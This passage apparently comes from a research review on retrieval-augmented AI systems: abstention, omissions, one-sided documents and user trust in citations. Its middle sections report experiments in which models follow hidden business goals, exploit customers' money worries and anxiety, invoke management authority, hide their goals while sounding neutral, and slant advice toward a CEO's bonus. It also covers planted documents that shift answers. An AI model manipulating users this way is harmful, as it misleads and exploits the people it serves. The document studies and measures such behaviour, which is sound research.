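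| Agent | 60.6% | 80% | 35% | 100% |

All three systems correctly abstained on all 20 questions without an answer. This is encouraging, but with so few questions, a system that abstained correctly 86% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, including its own abstentions. Poor search doesn't hurt performance on these questions, because there is nothing to find. For example, embedding search found the right document for only 24.8% of the roundabout questions but did as well here as the other methods.

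Even the best system answered fewer than 70% of all questions correctly. The correctness score counts both invented answers and mistaken "I can't find that" responses as wrong, so it doesn't show how often the systems abstained when the collection contained the answer. The perfect score on unanswerable questions doesn't show this either.

Scores were lowest on questions that needed every relevant document, where the researchers had spread the necessary facts across groups of 4 to 10 documents. The agent found 59.0% of these documents but answered only 35% of the questions correctly, while keyword search found 46.5% and answered 40% correctly. A model with only some of the relevant documents in its context can easily write an answer that looks complete.

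On the questions with conflicting documents, results were better when the search found more of the necessary documents. Keyword search found 82.5% of them and embedding search found 55.0%.

Adding documents can make existing ones harder to find. As the researchers enlarged the collection from 5,000 documents to the full set, the share of necessary documents in the top ten results fell for both keyword and embedding search. A page can therefore be missing from the search results even though it is still in the collection.

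Most of the researchers work at Onyx, which sells software for searching company documents and runs the test's public leaderboard. Onyx has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary search does poorly on such documents, but it has released the data and code so others can check the results.

### A test with far fewer refusals

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, got very different results from a test with almost the same name. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, built 983 expert-checked cases from 491 real queries in fields such as energy, medicine, law and finance. In 227 of these cases, the retrieved documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the rest.

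The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly refused to answer in 42.7% of these cases. GPT-4.1 did so in about 10%, and the open model Qwen3-30B-Instruct in 6.6%. Another 309 cases contained contradictory documents. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the contradiction most often, in 44.3% of them, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%.

The difference between the two tests may be partly due to model age. The tests had no models in common, and GPT-5.4 is newer than all 13 models in EnterpriseRAG.

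The subject matter probably also made a difference. GPT-5.4 can't have learned private facts about an invented company, so it had little to draw on when the documents gave no answer. Models have learned a lot about law, medicine and finance, and EnterpriseRAG counts an answer from memory as a failure even if it is true. In one example from its grading instructions, the question is what the capital of France is, and the passage provided mentions only the Eiffel Tower in Paris. A model that answers "Paris" is marked as having failed to refuse.

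The requests in EnterpriseRAG are also more complicated, with about eight instructions each on matters such as format, tone, length and citations. A model that has to produce a report with five headings may fill in all five whether or not it has the evidence. In cases with explicit rules for handling evidence, all 13 models were significantly better at pointing out contradictions, but only two refused significantly more often. The researchers did not assign these rules at random, so other differences between the cases may have affected the comparison.

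The two tests also score conflicts between documents differently. EnterpriseRAG-Bench requires the right answer, while EnterpriseRAG requires the model to report that the documents disagree. A model that uses the newer of two deadlines without mentioning the older one would pass EnterpriseRAG-Bench and fail EnterpriseRAG.

Neither test gives a good estimate of how often a particular company's system will abstain correctly. The 100% result is more relevant to short questions about private matters, and the 42.7% result to long requests on subjects the model has learned about. The question about the sale coat falls between the two, because the policy is private but the model has learned what shops usually do.

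### How documents can discourage abstention

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that adding documents often made models less likely to abstain (say they don't know). Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so a model without documents has an unusually good reason to abstain. Some of the drop in abstention is also desirable, because the documents often contained the answer.

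To separate good answers from unsupported ones, Joren and colleagues defined a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. They labeled 115 difficult examples by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time, so they used the model to sort larger sets.

In the hand-labeled examples with insufficient context, the five models abstained 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time. GPT-4o was wrong least often. These percentages come from only about 52 examples, and newer models have replaced all five.

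*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by two of the researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports a more dramatic result. Gemma, a fairly small open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison concerns documents that don't contain enough information, though other blogs have presented it as the effect of outdated documents. An outdated refund page would usually count as sufficient context, because it gives a plausible answer to a question about refunds.

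The two percentages also cover different sets of questions. The 10.2% is for all the questions, while the 66.1% is only for those whose documents lacked the answer. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not account for the whole rise.

Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would also block correct answers, because the leading models in the study answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly on the larger sets. Some of these questions could be answered correctly by a lucky guess between yes and no, and in others the documents filled a gap in what the model had already learned. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 percentage points.

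Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of examples with "I don't know", choosing only questions with insufficient context, and trained the small model Mistral 7B on the result. On one dataset, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% afterward.

### The same question with and without the key fact

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by giving models each question twice, once with the key fact in the context and once with it removed, blurred or replaced. A model passes a pair only if it answers the first time and abstains the second, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. The test has 3,344 pairs, and the researchers instructed all 39 models to answer only from the context.

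Thirty-five of these models were more likely to answer when the key fact was missing than to abstain when it was present. The table shows averages for some of them.

| Model | Answered without the key fact | Abstained despite having it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning first | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1% | 5.6% |
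| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning first | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Reasoning before answering made 10 of the 12 Qwen models in the test more likely to answer when the key fact was missing. In EnterpriseRAG, by contrast, the reasoning version of a much larger Qwen model correctly refused 18.1 points more often than the non-reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training which rewards only correct answers may teach models to attempt an answer regardless of the evidence, but this wouldn't explain why reasoning had the opposite effect in EnterpriseRAG. Operators should therefore test their own model with reasoning on and off.

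Models sometimes answered correctly even when the documents lacked the key fact, because they had learned it in training. In most model families, larger models did this more often. The questions were mainly about public facts, and such answers can be useful there. But if the missing fact is the shop's policy on sale goods, a model that answers anyway is guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained four small models to abstain when the evidence was missing. In one experiment, every training question that required combining several facts came with enough evidence, and every question that required a single fact came without it. Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking the evidence. After this training, it still answered 63.4% of the several-fact questions when the evidence was missing, and it abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact questions when the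 evidence was there. Training on each question both with and without enough evidence brought all the error rates for these two types below 20%.

An operator could make the same mistake by training a system on answerable questions about refunds and unanswerable ones about salaries. The system might learn to decline all questions about salaries, even after someone adds the salary policy. The experiments used only open models, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

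### Omissions that don't trigger abstention

If the refund page gives 60 days and leaves out an exception for sale goods, a system has no obvious reason to abstain, because the page contains a plausible answer and the context appears sufficient. The model sees the same page whether the author forgot the exception, assumed that all the staff knew it, or left it out on purpose. Its answer of 60 days also gets full marks for faithfulness.

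Models can have trouble spotting omissions even when they have the complete original for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to software code, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines missing. The models had to list the missing lines. Their F1 score falls if they overlook missing lines or list lines that are still there.

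The best average scores were 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both when reasoning before answering. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. Omissions were much harder to find than additions. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on software. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern because a single missing exception can change what a policy means.

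Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the models' attention mechanism, because a missing line leaves no text to attend to. Consistent with this, marking where each line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. An operator can add such markers only if someone already knows where the gaps are. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be better at comparing two texts. But when a company's page is incomplete, there is usually no complete version to compare it with.

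More recent work has found a similar weakness in models that check other models' writing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They created 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest.

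Eight reviewer designs gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. A reviewer that guessed would do so half the time. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several reviews didn't make the reviewers usefully better at finding omissions.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean ones. Another found 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

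The same approach could work for a knowledge base if the people who maintain it have a list of what each policy should cover, such as sale goods, gifts and damaged items. The software could then check for each topic separately, but it would miss any exception that nobody thought to list.

### Summaries that preserve a gap

Many organizations now use AI systems to write meeting notes, case summaries and help pages, and some of these go back into the knowledge base. A summary that leaves something out then becomes a source for later answers. Suppose a manager says in a meeting that the shop will refund sale goods only as store credit, but the AI-written notes record the refund and leave out the store credit condition. When a customer asks, the system finds the notes and tells her she can get her money back. If staff use that answer to write a new help page, the knowledge base will have two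 documents with the same gap.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Their own related survey of 565 notes from three commercial products found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The most common failures were missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. These rates may not apply to office meeting notes, but office summaries can also omit important details.

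The losses can add up when people summarize earlier summaries. If each round keeps 90% of the important facts, about 73% will remain after three rounds. The last summary may match the previous one perfectly and still lack facts that were lost earlier, so a reviewer who compares only those two can't find what is missing.

This can happen even if the retriever has no preference for machine-written text. A summary often states the main points in a single chunk, while the original discussion is spread over many, so the summary may match a short question better. AI-written documents can also be so similar that several appear in the top ten search results, leaving less room for the original. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues asked a model to write 100 company documents from only an overview of the business, and another model judged that over 40% of them were very similar to another document in the set.

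An operator can reduce this risk by labeling AI-written summaries and linking each one to its source. The system could then open the source when a question depends on details, as agents with access to full documents can already do. Checking a summary against a list of facts from the original before filing it would catch some omissions, though Fox and colleagues' results suggest it would miss many. Keeping the original searchable also helps, because once someone deletes it, no remaining document may show what the summary omitted.

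## Experiments with one-sided documents and hidden business goals

An operator may also leave facts out on purpose. For example, a shop might document its paid warranty but not the free repairs that the law guarantees for, say, the first two years after someone buys a washing machine. The shop could also document both and steer customers toward the warranty by instructing the model to sell it.

If the shop leaves the page out, a customer who asks about her machine breaking down next year will read that the warranty covers parts and labor. The answer is faithful to the warranty page and cites it correctly, but she may still pay for repairs she could have had for free.

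If the shop instead instructs the model to play down one of the pages, the model still has both in its context and may mention the free repairs anyway. Anyone who reads the instruction can also see what the shop wanted, whereas a selected collection looks like any other.

### Adding true documents from one side

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a collection gains documents that are accurate but argue only one side. They used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics and a collection of about 52,000 documents. They added as many as seven documents per topic, either all in favor or all against. A language model wrote the 588 one-sided documents. Two people checked 252 of them and judged that all 252 took a clear side and made claims their sources supported.

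For each question, the retriever picked five passages and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer. Another model, GPT-5 mini, labeled the answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The stance score is

s = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all labeled answers,

so it runs from −1 to +1. Without any added documents, it was +0.043.

| Added documents as a share of those arguing about the topic | All added documents in favor | All added documents against |
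|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. This took little material, since even at the highest share, an average of fewer than two of the five passages were added documents. Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, shifted in the same directions, with scores of +0.318 to +0.495 when the added documents were in favor. When the added documents were against, Google's Gemma 4 31B moved much less than the others, to −0.095.

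The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. In the other, software labeled the retrieved passages by stance and gave the model two in favor, two against and one neutral, looking further down the search results if one kind ran short. The table shows the scores at the highest share of added documents.

| Remedy | All added documents in favor | All added documents against |
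|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced passages only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing the passages accounted for most of the improvement, and it also helped when nobody had added any documents. With both remedies, graders' scores for how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and scores for source support barely changed.

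Ordinary methods of varying search results are not a substitute for balancing, because passages can differ in wording and argument and still support the same side. One common method penalizes passages that resemble those already chosen. When opposing documents were added, this method let slightly fewer of them through than balancing did, but the answers still leaned toward the opposing side, at −0.148.

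Balancing is seriously limited, though, because it can only pick opposing passages that are in the collection. Yang, Dong and colleagues added documents to one side but never removed the other, so their software still had opposing passages to find. If the shop has deleted its page on free repairs, the software will fill the empty places with more passages about the warranty. Forced balance would also be a mistake on a question with a well-established answer, because two passages against that answer could make it look doubtful. The researchers deliberately chose topics that have no well-established answer.

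They designed the experiment around an outsider who plants documents in a collection that takes in web pages or user uploads. Earlier research has shown that a few planted documents can change a system's answers even when the collection is very large, though most of that research concerned false documents. Such an outsider can usually only add material, while the operator can also remove it. No experiment with planted documents measures the effect of removing material.

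### When the model has every side

A model could slant an answer even when its passages are balanced, by choosing which facts to repeat. To isolate this step, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models 1,907 questions about US political news, each with three articles, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a center outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Every model received all three articles, so neither the document collection nor the retriever could cause differences between the models' answers.

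To find out which facts reached the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer each question from one article at a time, then split those answers into about 71,400 single facts. Roughly 47,000 appeared in more than one outlet's account. Of the facts that only one outlet gave, software labeled about 5,200 as slanted, meaning that including them, even if true, could sway a reader's view of the people or events. People agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, and the software matched their combined labels about as well as one would expect given that level of agreement.

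Models repeated slanted facts, but the evidence that they repeated one side's more often was weak. Four models each repeated a larger share of the right-leaning outlets' slanted facts than of the center outlets', by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but each difference was within the margin of error. On a smaller sample of 500 questions, the pattern did not hold for every model, and several newer models repeated the center outlets' slanted facts most.

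Attempts to make the answers more neutral mostly made them less informative. When the researchers told the small model Qwen2-7B to be neutral, the proportion of slanted facts in its answers fell from 10.0% to 6.7%. But its coverage, the share of the other facts that it included, fell from 54.0% to 42.8%. Training Llama-2-7B to prefer less slanted answers cut the proportion from 7.9% to 2.6% and halved its coverage. (The paper also reports that this training increased the share of each side's slanted facts that the model repeated, which is hard to reconcile with shorter answers containing proportionally fewer of them.)

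All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. The results can't be compared directly with the stance scores, because they count facts rather than conclusions. Still, the two experiments suggest that an operator worried about slanted answers should look first at the passages the model receives.

### Tilt from the retriever

Those passages depend on both the collection and the retriever. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, separated the two by building collections with equal numbers of documents for each viewpoint. They searched for a claim without asking for either side. On average, 58.5% of the results supported the claim, whereas an unbiased retriever would give 50%. The figures ranged from about 55% to 66%. (For one of the six retrievers, the supporting and opposing shares add up to 107.5%, so at least one of its figures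 must be wrong.) In a similar test with news articles, all six retrievers returned more from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning or center ones. Because the collections were balanced, the tilt came from the retrievers.

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) used ordinary collections and measured how much each part contributed. Its 3,208 questions were on debatable matters, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and had an average of 2.3 viewpoints each. A small language model judged whether a passage expressed a viewpoint. The researchers checked whether the top five passages covered every viewpoint, and then whether a pool of the top 100 passages from each of several retrievers did.

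| Collection | All viewpoints in the large pool | All viewpoints in the top five, best retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62.7% | 17.9% |
| Google results for the question | 81.0% | 35.4% |
| Snapshot of the web | 89.2% | 39.5% |

The web snapshot held all the viewpoints for at least 89% of questions, but the best retriever put them all in the top five results for fewer than 40%, so most of the failures there came from the retriever. Gaps in the collection were a bigger problem with Wikipedia, where even the large pool missed at least one viewpoint for over a third of the questions.

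Chen and Choi also found that searching for a statement on one side of a debate shifted the results toward that side. A customer who asks "Why should I get the warranty?" may therefore receive mostly reasons to buy it, even if the shop has documented the free repairs. One retriever's score on the web snapshot rose from 30.6% to 33.7% when a model wrote out several viewpoints and the retriever searched for each one. The retrievers in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

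Standard tests rarely measure this problem. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 datasets for evaluating RAG and found only one that tests whether a system can summarize a range of opinions. Two others, by Zhao and colleagues and by Chen and Choi, partly test this, and the review cites their 58.5% and 40% results. The other 33 are based on the assumption that each question has a right answer. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that common scores can't detect what a system has left out.

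A related paper from Amazon, *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), measures the exclusion directly. It gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A retriever that picks the reviews most similar to the question may return only satisfied ones. The method places each review on a seven-step scale from −30 (very negative) to +30 (very positive) and calculates

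W = 10 × Σ |R(s) − C(s)|,

where R(s) is the share of retrieved reviews at step s or below, C(s) is the same share for the whole collection, and the sum covers every step except the last. Suppose the satisfied reviews are all at +20 and the complaints at −20. Five satisfied reviews give 10 × 4 × 0.4 = 16, because the shares differ by 0.4 at four steps. Three satisfied reviews and two complaints give 0, a perfect match.

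On three real sets of reviews and forum posts, ordinary search had W scores between 10.3 and 13.6. Choosing documents to reduce W cut it by at least 43%. This method corrects the retriever, but it normally judges the results against the collection itself. If the hotel deletes the complaints before anyone builds the index, five positive reviews will score a perfect 0. Thakur and colleagues allow for an outside standard, such as star ratings, which could reveal the difference but couldn't restore the missing reviews.

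### Goals that customers never see

Experiments on instructions have been larger. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios, from insurance to health care, and collected 619,600 replies. Each scenario had two options. The researchers asked the model 20 times which one it recommended, and kept the scenario only if the model clearly preferred one. They then told the model to get the customer to choose the other.

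In one scenario, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was extremely tight. When the model had no business goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The table shows how often nine open models pushed the operator's option under different instructions.

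| Instruction | Replies pushing the operator's option |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Get the customer to choose the option | 54.1% |
| Same, with a statement that management and lawyers approved the goal | 62.5% |
| Same, with points for success and advice to consider the customer's fears | 69.3% |
| Same goal, but hide it and sound like a neutral advisor | 26.2% |

With the plain instruction, the three Gemini models pushed the option in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%, while GPT-6.1-sol stayed at or below 2.1% under every instruction. An operator's choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of the instruction.

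The researchers also tested whether models exploited what customers revealed about themselves. They paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Giving the open models a goal made them use the customer's situation as a sales argument more, and the increase was 10.4 points larger when money was tight than when it was not. The increase was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite with money worries, exploiting them less. In one reply, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

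Some models also cited the operator's authority to persuade customers. When the instruction described the goal as company policy, 11.4% to 29.2% of the Gemini models' replies presented the option to the customer as policy or as backed by management. One model used this argument to talk a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery.

Jiang and colleagues then asked whether an outsider who sees only the conversation could detect such behavior. They trained small models to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best one was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and large models without special training averaged at most 62%.

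The 79% figure does not measure whether a hidden goal was behind the reply, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. Detectors could usually recognize goal-driven replies when the operator had not tried to hide the goal. When the instruction told the model to hide it, detectors scored 53.3 on replies from commercial models, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two people who judged 50 hidden-goal examples were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training detectors on several kinds of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score to 84.3.

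The experiment covered only single replies to invented customers, and the goal always conflicted with the model's own recommendation. It measured what the models wrote but not what customers did afterward, which other researchers have tested using advisers with hidden goals.

Customers may have a simple defense against some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier finding that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator nudged them to. In its tests, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The title suggests asking for a table, which can help when the model has the facts about both flights. But the table won't include free repairs that the shop has left out of the knowledge base, unless the model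 already knows about them.

### Advice that favors the boss

An operator can also slant advice without giving the model a goal. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to fund a research program or a marketing campaign. Each model received a document about the investment and another describing a $250,000 bonus the CEO would earn if operating income reached $9.8 million. Cutting the investment would raise this year's income but could cost the company more later. The instructions required objective advice that considered long-term value.

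The researchers varied whether the company was on course to miss the target or pass it, and whether the model reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor. Over 5,757 trials, they recorded the share of the investment that the model recommended cutting. Putting the bonus at risk raised that share by 8.1 percentage points when the model reported to the CEO, 3.5 points when it reported to the board and 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor.

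The evidence for loyalty is the difference between these increases. The difference between the CEO and the auditor was 3.8 points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.065). The difference between the CEO and the board and auditor combined was 4.2 points (p = 0.027). A follow-up gives stronger support. Putting a bonus at risk raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor, compared with 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. There was no detectable effect on an equipment purchase that left operating income unchanged.

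Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when they reported to the CEO and the bonus was at risk. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose models to include both kinds, so the result doesn't show how common this behavior is among models in general. Newer versions have also replaced several of the models.

The bias came from combining a line about whom the model reports to with a true document about executive pay. Both look harmless, and the operator of an internal AI system could easily include them without meaning to bias anything. A general request to identify conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect. An instruction that named the bonus as a conflict and told the model to ignore it reduced the effect of putting the bonus at risk from 9.7 to 1.9 points in four models, but someone has to notice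 the conflict before they can write that instruction.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of the instruction studies shows how a model will behave when the operator has chosen which documents go into its knowledge base. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the operator's option, but its instructions stated the operator's goal explicitly, and it could compare the two choices. If the shop leaves the free repairs out of its documents, the same model is given no such goal and may have nothing to compare with the warranty, so it can mislead the customer while following every instruction honestly.

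The detectors may also fail on answers based on selected documents, because they learned to recognize replies that use a customer's worries as a sales argument, and these answers can be calm, polite and neutral in tone. Even finding the model's own preference first would often fail, because the model may have no informed preference about a company's private products without the documents the company chose.

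No published experiment appears to have measured how much a company's choice of documents for its own knowledge base slants the answers. The closest is *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which compared answers from a curated collection with answers from the open web. Reviewers found that 48.5% of the curated system's answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web-based ones. Of the curated answers that did not address the question, 87% carried a disclaimer about what the documents contained. When the collection did cover a question, the answers were typically of high quality. The study measured the collection's coverage and did not test whether its omissions favored anyone.

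For a direct test, researchers could give the same system two collections of documents, one with everything the company holds on a subject and one with only what the company chose to include. They could ask both versions the same questions and have independent experts judge whether the differences between the answers would change a customer's decision. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they don't have the documents the company left out, and a company that left them out to mislead has little reason to share them.

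The experiment by Yang, Dong and colleagues is the best available indication of what such a test might find, but it could overstate or understate the effect. It used public controversies, on which models have usually learned arguments from both sides. On a private matter, a model has learned less that could offset the documents, so the effect could be larger. But many questions to a company system are about opening hours or delivery dates, where it hardly matters which documents are selected.

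### Where selection becomes deception

Every collection leaves things out. The shop has no pages about other shops' washing machines, and few customers would expect any. A narrow collection can also be more reliable than the open web. In the public information service, the model usually replied that its documents lacked the answer instead of inventing one. An operator can reasonably restrict a system to certain topics and have it recommend the operator's own products, as a salesperson would.

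Customers can allow for promotion when they recognize it. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 advertising policy, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes, treats promotional messages as deceptive if consumers can't identify them as advertising and are misled into thinking the messages are independent or impartial. By that standard, a company may tell its system to promote the warranty openly, but not to promote it while sounding like a neutral advisor.

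The same idea can apply to documents. An operator deceives a reader when it knowingly leaves out something that would change her decision and lets her believe the answer took it into account. If she asks what the paid warranty covers, the shop can answer from the warranty page alone. But if she asks what her options are when the machine breaks down, an answer that lists only the warranty implies that she has no free option. If the shop removed the free-repair page to create that impression, it deceived her, even though every sentence in the answer is true.

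A customer loses the same money whether the shop deliberately left a page out of its documents or nobody wrote it, so the shop's intent affects blame more than harm. But once a customer complains and the shop decides to leave the gap, it becomes hard to call the gap an accident.

One way to test an operator's selection of documents is to ask whether it would still serve its purpose if the operator disclosed it. An honest shop can say "This assistant answers only from our product pages" and lose very little. A company that loads five favorable trial reports and leaves out five unfavorable ones would lose its advantage by admitting it. Disclosure alone may not protect readers, though. The students in Farina and colleagues' experiment knew that senders were choosing what to show, but still gave the evidence too much weight. If a missing fact concerns someone's health or legal rights, the operator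 should include it rather than rely on a general notice.

Political sources are a harder case. When Truth Social, President Trump's social media platform, launched an AI search tool in August 2025, Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that users might find their results limited to a narrow set of typically Trump-supporting outlets. Readers who know a newspaper's politics can allow for its choice of sources, but people tend to expect a search tool to show them what is available. If such a tool names the outlets it searches, users can treat it as a partisan news digest. Otherwise, they may mistake agreement among five outlets for independent confirmation.

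## Studies of people: what users and staff notice

An outdated or one-sided document does less harm if somebody notices the problem. When the shop's system cites the old refund page, the customer might open the page and doubt it, a cashier might remember that the period is now 60 days, or whoever maintains the page might notice that it is out of date. Researchers have run experiments on readers like the customer, but the evidence about staff who maintain the documents comes mostly from interviews.

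*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. A reader may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still rely on it when it is wrong.

### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the software replaced the citations with random links from other people's questions.

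Participants trusted answers more when they included citations, even if the links were random, and relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small. The paper's test statistics imply that the number of citations explains only about 0.7% of the variation in ratings.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated them for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. Reference links significantly raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or made-up links raised them as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

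In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random links lowered trust compared with relevant ones. This may be because participants who hovered over a random link saw an address that plainly had nothing to do with the question, whereas an invented reference can look right.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed how confident the model was in each part of its answer. The highlighting made people trust the answer less, whether the confidence was high or low. An operator who wants customers to trust its system therefore has some reason to add citations and leave out confidence highlighting, even if the documents are unreliable.

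### How often people open the source

Ding and colleagues found that participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Just hovering over a citation to see the address counted as a check. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one. The data are from March 2024, and habits may have changed since.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similarly low engagement with references in a small study. They had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. Engagement was highest with ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Customers who want to return a coat have less reason to check references than students asked to judge accuracy, though the customers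 may care more about the answer.

A low rate of checking would matter less if people checked the answers most likely to be wrong. Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked, but doubt may have led them to check, or checking may have lowered their trust. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. A click may therefore reflect interest in the subject as much as suspicion, so an operator can't use click statistics to measure how carefully customers check answers.

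Page design can help people check sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people often skip links to outside pages but engage more with evidence shown alongside the answer, for example under a dropdown button. In one of those experiments, checking sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on it too much.

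### When the source confirms the error

Checking an answer against its source works best when the model has misread the source. If the refund page lists 60 days and the system answers 30, a customer who opens the page will see the mistake. But if the page is out of date and also lists 30 days, she will see the wrong answer in the shop's own words and have more reason to believe it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 customer questions, 50 answers were wrong because of lapsed pages. Suppose the model also misreads a current page 20 times. If customers open the source for one answer in ten and spot every mismatch, they will catch about two of the 20 misreadings and none of the 50 errors from lapsed pages. Even if they opened every source, they would catch only 20 of the 70 wrong answers.

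*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI tool that extracts data from texts. Participants who saw the retrieved passage judged accuracy about as well as those who had the full text, and faster. Explanations written by a language model also saved time but made people less likely to detect errors.

In data extraction, an answer is normally right if it matches the text, so the passage is a good standard to check against. A passage from a company policy may not be a good standard, because a notice that the policy has lapsed can be in another chunk of the document. A reader who opens the whole document is more likely to see the notice, if someone wrote one.

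None of these experiments tested whether people notice the error when an answer accurately reflects an outdated document. Their results probably overstate how well readers would do in that case, because the most natural check, comparing the answer with its source, would make the answer look correct. Readers need information from outside the passage to notice the error. A cashier who attended the meeting about the new refund period has that information, but a new employee or a customer usually doesn't.

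### Advisers with a hidden goal

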